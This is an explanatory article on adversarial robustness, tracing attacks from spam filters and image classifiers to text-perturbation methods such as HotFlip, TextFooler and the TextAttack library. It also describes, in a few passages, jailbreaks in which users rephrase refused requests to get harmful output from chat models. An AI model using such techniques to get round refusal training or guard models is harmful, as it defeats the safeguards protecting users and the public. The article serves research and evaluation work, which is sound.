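# Adversarial robustness in NLP and in AI safety: how one term came to mean two things

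## What it means to attack a language model

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example, a term that comes from 2013 work on image recognition. Two research communities have since applied the idea to language. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, robustness usually means that a model gives the same correct answer when someone misspells or rewords its input. In AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, it usually means that a chat model keeps refusing harmful requests when a user tries to get around the refusal.

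*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack in the NLP sense. A program labels film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the program label it positive, although the reviewer's opinion has not changed.

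In the safety kind of attack, a user asks a chat model for something harmful, the model refuses, and the user gets an answer by asking for the same thing in other words. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists rephrasing among the ways users still obtain harmful outputs. BISI is a British institute, and its report summarizes the government-backed review of the same name by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

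### Models, refusals and attackers

The review program is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Each test review has a known correct label, so a mistake is easy to recognise. A chat model is a language model, a program that takes text and predicts how it continues. It processes text as tokens, which can be characters, words or pieces of words. The model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. A classifier can also be a language model. The one in the film example is Google's language model BERT, with extra training on reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes.

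A language model trained only on internet text reproduces much of what is in that text, including abuse and prejudice, so developers train it further. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the two usual steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on tasks that come with written instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely and the others less likely. When the preferred response to a harmful request is to decline, the model learns to decline, which is called refusal training. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden topics, so it is not guaranteed to refuse every phrasing of a harmful request. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reports that some developers also filter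 inputs and outputs after release. A filter that is a separate classifier is called a guard model.

A perturbation is a change to an existing input, such as a typo, a synonym or a paraphrase. It is semantics-preserving if it leaves the meaning, and so the correct answer, unchanged. Perturbation robustness is how well a model keeps its correct answers under semantics-preserving changes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, and jailbreak robustness is how well the model keeps refusing when users try to jailbreak it. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, from the documentation of the open-source testing library TextAttack, notes that an attacker can also write an adversarial example from scratch, without perturbing an existing input.

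Nobody can sensibly call a model robust without saying against what. Security researchers answer with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, set out a detailed version. The attacker may want to slip past the system, to make it useless for everyone else, or to extract private information from it. The attacker's knowledge has up to four components, which they write as

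$$\theta = (\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{X}, f, w),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of features the model looks at, $f$ the learning algorithm and $w$ the parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. An attacker who knows all four makes a white-box attack. One who can only send inputs and look at the outputs makes a black-box attack, and gray-box covers the range between. In everyday use white-box often means just access to the parameters.

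The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the white-box assumptions very strong but justifies them as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. It calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Biggio and Roli caution that a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. For example, someone attacking a program that recognises animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals. They can train a substitute model on similar pictures, attack that model, and try the results on the real target.

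In the film example, the attacker wants a wrong label, can query the classifier, and may swap words for near-synonyms. In the chat example, the user wants the content itself, usually has only the chat window, and may type anything. Researchers formalised the chat threat model later.

### Spam filters

Spammers were attacking text classifiers before researchers had a theory of such attacks. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spam filters based on naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, worked well at first. Spammers then learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Engineers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones.

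It helps to see why the tricks worked. A naive Bayes filter gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{P(X_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i \mid \text{legit})}$$

Each $X_i$ stands for a feature of the message, such as whether it contains a certain word. Words that are more common in spam raise the total, words that are more common in legitimate mail lower it, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. A spammer can therefore disguise words that raise the total or add words that lower it.

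Dalvi and colleagues treated this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary may alter spam but not other people's legitimate mail, and every alteration has a cost, partly because a message too mangled to sell the product is worthless to its sender. The adversary's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through, and to make them only if the gain exceeds the cost. The classifier can then anticipate this move, and in their experiments a filter that did so could greatly outperform an ordinary one. However, they assumed that each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, which they conceded is unlikely in practice.

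Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, asked a year later what a less well-informed spammer could do. They built two filters, one of them naive Bayes, from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label, and counted how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past each filter. For a spammer with no feedback, adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and 150 or fewer were enough against either filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones got through needed only 30. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining helped the filters.

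Biggio and Roli recount that the contest spread to images in 2005, when spammers began putting their messages inside attached pictures. Once filters started extracting the text, spammers responded by adding visual noise. Biggio and Roli date the field to the spam papers of 2004 and complain that newer work places its start a decade later, with research on images. NIST traces it further back, to a 1988 theoretical paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li.

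### Images and the numerical bound

The term "adversarial example" itself comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture that a neural network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. If $x$ is the list of pixel values, $r$ the change, $f$ the classifier and $l$ the wrong label, the problem is

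$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value), and the last condition keeps all $m$ values within the allowed range. Solving this exactly is hard, but an approximate search succeeded for every picture tried, on every network studied. In one set, the network classified every altered picture as an ostrich, though the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

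A model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a much smaller change chosen to fool it. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. NIST notes that Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar method in the same year, for classifiers that separate malicious inputs from benign ones.

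Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the problem round. They fixed the permitted size of the change in advance and searched for a failure within it. This gives the definition that most later work on images uses. An adversarial example is an input $x'$ such that

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x) = y, \qquad f(x') \ne y,$$

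where $y$ is the correct label and $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The bound $\epsilon$ has a justification outside the model. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a classifier has no good reason to respond to differences that the file format itself throws away. In their best-known demonstration $\epsilon$ was 0.007, the size of that smallest step for the network in question.

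Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple model to explain how small changes to an image can have a large effect. Suppose a model scores an image $x$ by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, so that the score is $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image shifts the score by $w^\top \eta$. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is here the average size of a weight. With an average weight size of 0.01, changing each of 150,000 values by only 0.007 raises the score by 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model to have the same weakness.

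The bound ensures that the right answer stays the same. If the change is too small to see, a picture of a panda is still a picture of a panda, and nobody has to check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remark in *Position* that the bound was only ever a stand-in for visual similarity. Failing within it shows that a model is not robust, but a model that passes may still fail on a rotated or badly lit picture. The bound did, however, give everyone the same problem, which made methods comparable. The definition is still in use, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), and Rando and colleagues call even this "toy" version of the problem largely unsolved.

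### Why the bound does not carry over to text

An attacker can raise a pixel value from 0.500 to 0.507, but can't make such a small change to a word, because no word lies 0.7% of the way from "film" to "television". Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and an attacker can change those numbers slightly. However, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) note in their survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, that the result may not match any word.

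Changes to text are also visible. Two different images can look identical, but according to TextAttack's documentation, two texts that a reader can't tell apart are the same text. A small edit can also greatly change what a text means, whereas altering one pixel never turns a picture of a cat into a picture of another animal. Deleting a negation, for example, changes the sentiment of a sentence, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

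No limit $\epsilon$ on the number of edited letters or words can allow the harmless changes and exclude the others. Adding one letter to turn "film" into "films" is harmless, but changing one letter turns "the sequel is now watchable" into "the sequel is not watchable", and the classifier should then change its verdict. A good paraphrase may share hardly a word with the original and still mean the same thing.

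NLP researchers have had to replace the bound with other criteria. TextAttack's documentation divides these into visual similarity, where the altered text looks much like the original apart from a few typos, and semantic similarity, where it is a paraphrase. In both cases, a person or another program has to judge whether the correct answer is still the same, and Morris and colleagues found that published attacks had often changed it.

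Jailbreaks lack a bound for a different reason. Rando and colleagues point out that for images the right answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. But a harmful output is one the model should never produce, whatever the input, so a user can rewrite a request completely without having to stay close to an original. The only limit on the rewording, if there is one, is the kind Dalvi and colleagues described for spam, where the new version must still get the user what they wanted.

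### Two reasons for looking

Carlini and colleagues separate two motives for studying adversarial examples. One is to defend against real adversaries, such as people who want to get material past a content filter or malware past a detector. The other is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anybody would want to cause it. In their example, engineers may want to know how a self-driving car copes with the worst possible situation even if they do not believe an attacker would try to make it crash.

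The right test depends on the tester's motive. Someone defending a spam filter needs to know what spammers can find out and how much effort they can put in, which is why Lowd and Meek counted added words and compared spammers with and without feedback. Someone measuring the worst case can count any valid input, no matter how odd it looks or how long it took to find, and can reasonably use white-box access that no outsider has. Each failure found this way is certain, but the total is only a lower bound on the model's errors, since a better search might find more.

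The film example makes most sense as a measurement of this second sort, because it is hard to see who would gain from adding that "s". Jailbreaks fit both descriptions, since real users attempt them and researchers use them to test how far refusal training holds. Carlini and colleagues describe their experiments on chat models mainly as worst-case measurement. They say they have no particular practical adversary in mind, though they expect their attacks would also work for a malicious user.

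## Altered text as a test of language understanding, 2017 to 2020

Most early work on adversarial examples in NLP was worst-case measurement too. By 2017 neural networks were scoring close to people on some standard language tests, but many researchers doubted that the networks understood what they read, and altering the tests was a way to find out. Zhang and colleagues credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with the first adversarial examples for neural networks that process text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang tested programs that answer questions about a short passage. They mention spam detection as a task where resisting attacks may be a goal in itself, but their aim was to evaluate understanding.

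The models in this section date from 2020 or earlier, and their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions that people wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a stretch of words from the paragraph. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit when some of the words in a program's answer match the correct one. At the time, the best program scored 84.7% and people scored 91.2%.

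Jia and Liang suspected that the programs were matching keywords. In their test, one question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage gave the answer, John Elway. They added a sentence to the passage about a quarterback, Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A program that had answered correctly before the change now answered "Jeff Dean".

They wanted alterations that left the correct answer unchanged, so they added one sentence to the end of the passage and kept the question and the original text as they were. They chose this over paraphrasing, the obvious option, because they thought that programs could not yet paraphrase reliably enough.

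Their main method, AddSent, builds that sentence in four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", it first changes some words to related ones or opposites, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park". Next, it uses about 50 handwritten rules to turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowd workers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and other workers remove any that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer. The method tries the remaining versions on the program under test and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

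On 1,000 questions, AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang had not run twelve of these models while developing the method, so they had not tuned it to them. In 96.6% of the failures of four models they examined closely, the model had taken its answer from the added sentence. Even a randomly chosen approved sentence, selected without running the model, lowered these four models' F1 to between 39% and 47%.

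A second method, AddAny, does not require grammatical text. It starts with ten random common words and repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever candidate most lowers the model's expected score. This can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to different answers. The result is gibberish, often containing words from the question. The average score of the same four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%.

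AddSent also lowered people's scores, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Much of that drop was an artefact, because the method keeps the worst result from up to five versions and people make occasional mistakes on any text. When each question had one randomly chosen added sentence, people scored 89.2%.

Jia and Liang distinguished oversensitivity from overstability. An image classifier that changes its answer because of invisible noise is oversensitive, since it reacts to a difference that does not matter. The reading programs were overstable, because they treated a sentence about Tesla moving to Chicago in 1880 as much the same as one about Tadakatsu moving there in 1881. The experiment that started this line of research therefore fits the usual definition of perturbation robustness badly, since the added sentence brings in new information and only the correct answer stays the same. Most of the studies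 that followed looked for oversensitivity instead.

They also tried to fix one of the models by training it on passages with added sentences, which raised its score under AddSent from 34.8% to 70.4%. Then they changed the list of fake answers and put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2%, against 34.3% for a model without the extra training. Apparently it had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

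### Misspelled words

People can read text with a surprising number of misspellings, as a well-known internet meme with scrambled letters shows. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested whether systems that translate French, German and Czech into English could handle misspellings too. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The results below are for a French system they trained on clean text.

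| Change to the French text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 42.54 |
| Two letters swapped in each word | 10.52 |
| All letters scrambled except the first and last | 9.71 |
| All letters scrambled | 1.71 |
| One letter per word replaced by a neighbouring key | 8.26 |
| Real human errors | 17.42 |

The human errors in French came from Wikipedia's edit history, while those in German and Czech came partly or wholly from the writing of language learners. Belinkov and Bisk replaced every word for which they had a recorded error, about 40% of the words in the French test. The artificial changes affected nearly every word of four letters or more, and the full scramble affected every word. Few real documents contain so many errors, but smaller amounts also made the machine translations substantially worse. A German speaker who did not know the meme had no trouble translating a scrambled version of it.

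Correcting the spelling first helped only a little. Google Translate scored 43.3 on the clean French text and 16.7 on the text with human errors. Running Google's spell-checker and accepting its first suggestions raised the second score to 21.4. In Czech, where a misspelled word often has many possible corrections, the spell-checker made the translation slightly worse.

Training on misspelled text worked well against the kind of misspelling in the training data. A French system trained on keyboard typos scored 38.88 on new keyboard typos but only 16.86 on human errors, no better than a system without this training scored. Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to find out why. Roughly a third spelled the word as it sounds and another third left out letters, and their artificial noise produced neither kind of error. Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and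 human errors gave the best average score.

Later results from training on artificial errors were more encouraging. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), training on a different mixture of artificial noise recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to human errors. The same training made no significant difference on MTNT, a collection of noisy text from the internet.

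Neither study requires an attacker. The people who make a translation system fail in this way are language learners or people typing in a hurry, and they want it to work.

### Paraphrases

Jia and Liang had ruled out paraphrasing as too unreliable, but within a year two groups were using it. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to rewrite a sentence in a grammatical form chosen by the user. They trained it on more than 50 million paraphrase pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English and pairing the result with the original English. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled the structure of each sentence. Given a template for a sentence that opens with a prepositional phrase, the network turned "there is no pleasure in watching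 a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labelled the original correctly but the paraphrase incorrectly.

Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates to paraphrase each sentence, and counted the sentence as broken if the model was right about the original and wrong about at least one paraphrase. They broke 41.8% of the examples in a set of film-review sentences and 33.8% in a test of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary translation into Czech and back, which mostly swaps words without changing the grammar, broke about 20% on each task.

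Crowd workers who read samples of the paraphrases that changed a model's prediction agreed with the original label about 77% of the time, so some of the apparent errors were probably not errors. Researchers later disputed whether altered texts keep their meaning. Adding paraphrases to the training data reduced the share of examples with changed predictions to 31.4% for reviews and 19.8% for entailment, with no loss of accuracy on the original tests. Iyyer and colleagues caution that this shows robustness only to the templates they used.

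Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, wanted results a developer could act on. They too generated paraphrases by machine translation, through Portuguese and French, and kept those that changed a model's answer. They then looked for simple replacement rules that would change the model's answers across many sentences. For a program that answered questions about passages, replacing one question mark with two turned 3% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Asked "How long is the Rhine?", the program gave 1,230 km. With the extra question mark, it answered "more than 1,050,000".

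Other rules were just as mundane. Changing "color" to "colour" made a program that answers questions about pictures get 2.2% of its previously correct answers wrong, perhaps because its training data was mostly American. Changing "is" to "was" reversed 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct classifications of film reviews. The rules that experts wrote themselves caused only about a quarter to a third as many mistakes.

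Ribeiro and colleagues call these failures bugs. They regard the noisy images of earlier research as more of a security concern, since nobody expects to meet such images outside a deliberate attack, whereas people type "What's" instead of "What is" all the time. To fix the bugs, they applied the rules to the training data and retrained the models. On sentences that the rules had altered, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for questions about pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, with little change in ordinary accuracy. Nie (2019), in a Stanford reading-group post on *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also treats robustness as an engineering problem and compares it to building suspension bridges that withstand strong wind.

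### Estimating the effect of a substitution

Belinkov and Bisk, and Iyyer and colleagues, altered text without using the model, then checked which changes caused errors. This method finds typical errors but can easily miss the worst ones. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used white-box access to the model to search for the worst errors directly. It tested a classifier that processes news stories letter by letter and sorts them into four topics. In one story about a South African township, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's prediction from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

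With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 20-word review allows about 200,000 single-word substitutions, and running the model on each would be slow. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

The estimate uses the model's loss $J$, a number that is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss, and an attacker wants to raise it. Write the token at position $i$ as a list $x_i$ with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token actually present is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the entry for $a$ from 1 to 0 and the entry for $b$ from 0 to 1. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry, so the change in loss is approximately

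$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

This is the form in which Ebrahimi and colleagues give it. A language model's first step is to replace each token with its embedding, so the loss depends on $x_i$ only through the embedding $e_i$ at that position. By the chain rule, the derivative for token $b$ equals $e_b^\top \nabla_{e_i} J$, where $e_b$ is the embedding of $b$. The same holds for $a$, and the estimate becomes

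$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} J.$$

In words, it is the difference between the two embeddings multiplied by the gradient of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had used the same kind of linear approximation for images.

A toy sentiment classifier shows how this works. Suppose it represents each word by an embedding of two numbers, adds up the embeddings of the words in a review, and takes the dot product of the total with the weights $w = (2, -1)$ to get a score $s$. The probability that the review is positive is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the review "a pleasing film", the embedding of "pleasing" is $(0.6, 0.2)$, which contributes $2 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 1$ to the score, and the other two words contribute nothing. So $s = 1$ and $p \approx 0.73$, and the classifier correctly labels the review positive.

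The loss for a positive review is $J = -\ln p$, here 0.31. Its gradient with respect to the embedding of any word is

$$-(1-p)\,w = -0.27 \times (2, -1) \approx (-0.54,\ 0.27).$$

Replacing "pleasing" with "agreeable", whose embedding is $(0.1, 0.5)$, changes the embedding by $(-0.5, 0.3)$. The estimated change in loss is $(-0.5)(-0.54) + (0.3)(0.27) \approx 0.35$. The table gives the same calculation for two other words, along with the true change found by running the classifier again.

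| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | New probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enjoyable | (0.7, 0.1) | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.79 |
| satisfying | (0.3, 0.4) | +0.22 | +0.28 | 0.55 |
| agreeable | (0.1, 0.5) | +0.35 | +0.54 | 0.43 |

The estimates are too low for the larger changes because the loss curves upwards and the estimates are linear. They still rank the words correctly, which is all the attacker needs, and "agreeable" changes the verdict to negative. A real network is far less regular than this one, so the ranking can be wrong too. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps a short list of the most promising altered texts and recalculates the gradients after each step.

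When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, it made the news classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence for more than nine stories in ten. When the wrong label needed only more than 50% confidence, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People labelled 87.49% of the original stories correctly and 85.71% of the altered ones. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained the classifier on such altered stories, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, and the classifier also made slightly fewer errors on ordinary text.

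Replacing whole words was much harder than changing letters, because readers can see past a stray letter but a new word can easily reverse the meaning of a review. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar embedding, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) above 0.8. In the toy example, "agreeable" scores only 0.50, so the rule forbids it. "Satisfying" passes with 0.82 but does not change the classifier's verdict, so the attack fails. In the experiment, with one or two substitutions per review sentence, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right.

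The estimate proved more useful than that result suggests. *OutFlip* (2021) applies it to whole words to generate sample requests that a dialogue system should recognise as outside its scope, and researchers later adapted it to attack chat models.

### Synonyms

Other researchers had more success with words by searching more widely. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) assumed a black-box attacker who can see the model's predictions and confidence scores but not its gradients. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It makes 60 copies of a review, each with a different word replaced by a near-synonym that suits the context. The copies that come closest to fooling the model are the most likely to become parents. Each child takes its words at random from two parents and then has one more word replaced.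 The process repeats for up to 20 generations.

The sentiment model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time, and it classified 90% of film reviews correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews that the network had got right, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The network classified one scathing review as positive after the attack changed "terrible" to "horrific" and made a few similar swaps. On an entailment model the success rate was 70%. Alzantot and colleagues attributed the lower rate to the sentences, which averaged nine words and so offered few words to change. When 20 volunteers read the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. Retraining the network on 1,000 altered reviews brought no improvement on new ones.

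Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, made the same assumptions about the attacker but replaced the genetic algorithm with a simpler method, TextFooler. It finds the words that matter most to the model's prediction and replaces them with synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes. BERT was then among the strongest language models for such tasks, and hardly anyone had attacked it as a text classifier. The table shows the accuracy of two of their targets before and after the attack.

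| Model and task | Before | After | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, long film reviews | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| BERT, long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| BERT, short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| BERT, news topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT, entailment | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the short reviews but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% right, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. This suggests that BERT's verdicts depended mostly on a few words, so the result is evidence about understanding as well as about attacks.

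The altered texts also worked less well on models that the attack had not queried. The LSTM still correctly classified 85.1% of the long reviews that had fooled BERT. So an attacker who could not query the target and had to practise on a different model would have done much worse than the table suggests.

Two people judged each of 100 altered texts per task. Their labels matched the original labels for 92% of the short reviews and 85% of the entailment examples. Some word substitutions were obvious errors, such as "testify" for "show" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Retraining BERT on altered reviews raised its accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%.

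### An attack in four parts

By 2020 there were many such methods, and comparing them was hard. Each had its own code, and researchers had tested them on different models and different samples of text. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, observed that most of them were variations on one scheme and built an open-source library around it. The library divides an attack into four parts:

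- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for example by checking whether the label is now wrong.
- The constraints decide whether an altered text is acceptable, for example by requiring each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one.
- The transformation produces candidate changes, such as synonyms for a given word.
- The search method decides which changes to try, and in what order.

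HotFlip uses a gradient estimate to transform text and limits the changes with a similarity rule. TextFooler uses a different transformation and search method but has much the same goal.

A film review given by Morris and colleagues, "Perfect performance by the actor", can illustrate how TextFooler fits the scheme. A version of BERT labels the review positive with 99% confidence. The goal function is satisfied when the model gives any other label, which here can only be negative.

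The search method goes first. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's confidence in "positive" falls. For a word $w_i$ whose removal leaves the label unchanged, the importance score is

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}),$$

where $F_Y$ is the model's confidence in the correct label, $X$ the review and $X_{\setminus w_i}$ the review without that word. If the removal changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. "Performance by the actor" contains no praise, so "perfect" presumably comes out on top. "By" and "the" are off limits, because the library does not let an attack replace very common function words.

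The transformation then looks up up to 50 replacements for "perfect" in a set of word embeddings that other researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. The adjustment excludes most words that appear in the same contexts as "perfect" but aren't synonyms.

The first constraint is that the cosine similarity between the old and new words must be at least 0.5 (Jin and colleagues gave 0.7 in their description). "Spotless" is an adjective like "perfect", so it also passes the part-of-speech check. A third constraint uses a separate neural network to compare the meaning of the altered text with that of the original. However, the library's settings for TextFooler skip this comparison when a text has fewer than 15 words, so in our five-word review only the individual word is checked, not the meaning of the whole text.

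The search method now sends the remaining versions of the review to the model. If several change the label, TextFooler keeps the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next most important word. Here one substitution is enough to make the model label "Spotless performance by the actor" negative, with 100% confidence.

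### A shared library and its default attacker

The library came with 16 published attacks, each of which could be run with a single command, and 82 trained models to run them on, so researchers could compare attacks on equal terms. Alzantot and colleagues had reported a 97% success rate against an LSTM on long film reviews. The library's version, a faster variant with stricter rules about which words fit the context, succeeded 73.0% of the time. TextFooler's success rate was 100%, compared with the 99.7% originally reported.

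Researchers could also use the same tools to train models on the attacks. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 film-review sentences, and it scored 77.3% on ordinary text but 2.2% when attacked with TextFooler. After training against TextFooler, it scored 29.6% under attack, and its accuracy on ordinary text dropped to 61.9%.

Sharing the code also spread a particular threat model. Thirteen of the 16 attacks try to change the label that a classifier gives. Of the other three, one shortens a text as far as possible without changing its label, one makes a translation worse, and one changes every word of a model's output. All the attacks except HotFlip are black-box. A second paper called *TextAttack* (Morris, Yoo and Qi, 2020) explains that the library sends the model under test a list of texts and gets back a list of predictions, which for a classifier means a confidence score for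 every label. So anyone who ran the library with its standard settings was assuming an attacker who wants a wrong label, can query the model and see its confidence scores, and may swap words or letters as long as the result passes some automatic checks.

Alzantot et al. and Jin et al. had already made these assumptions. But the library let researchers pick an attack recipe from a list without deciding for themselves what the attacker could do, as they would have to when building an attack from scratch. It probably did more than any single paper to make these assumptions standard in research on perturbation robustness.

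The setting is sensible for finding a model's mistakes, but as a description of an adversary it omits the costs and limits on feedback that the spam researchers had considered. In the library's settings for TextFooler, queries are free and unlimited. For long film reviews, Morris and colleagues compared the attacks on 100 texts instead of 1,000, because some of the slower methods would have needed more than four days for the full number. They treated this as a matter of computing time, but a real attacker would also have to wait, and the model's owner might notice.

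Some researchers did give the attacker less access. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) let the attacker see only the model's predicted label and not its confidence, which is closer to what an outsider usually gets. They still measured success by the share of texts the model got wrong and the percentage of words changed, and on both measures they reported better results than earlier attacks that had more access.

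## The dispute over valid changes and real attackers, 2020 to 2022

By 2020 anyone could run TextFooler against a classifier and expect it to succeed more than 80% of the time. An attack counted as a success if the altered text changed the model's label and passed a few automatic checks on meaning. Some NLP researchers then showed the altered texts to people, who often disagreed with the checks. Others complained that the attacks looked nothing like what spammers or abusive users do. Zhang and colleagues had touched on both problems in their 2019 survey. Few of the attacks they reviewed included steps to keep the correct answer unchanged, and many produced errors that grammar-checking software could detect.

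### Four constraints on an altered text

Morris and colleagues made the fullest early case in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the 2020 paper that gives the "film" and "films" example. Because researchers had no common definition of a successful attack, Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text must fool the model and also satisfy whichever of four constraints the situation calls for. They illustrated the constraints with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

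- Semantics: the text keeps its meaning. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- Grammaticality: the change adds no grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee".
- Overlap: only a limited number of characters differ. Heavy misspelling breaks this one even if people can still read the line.
- Non-suspicion: a reader does not suspect that anyone has altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never used "gonna".

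An attacker may not need all four. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, but people who download a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it.

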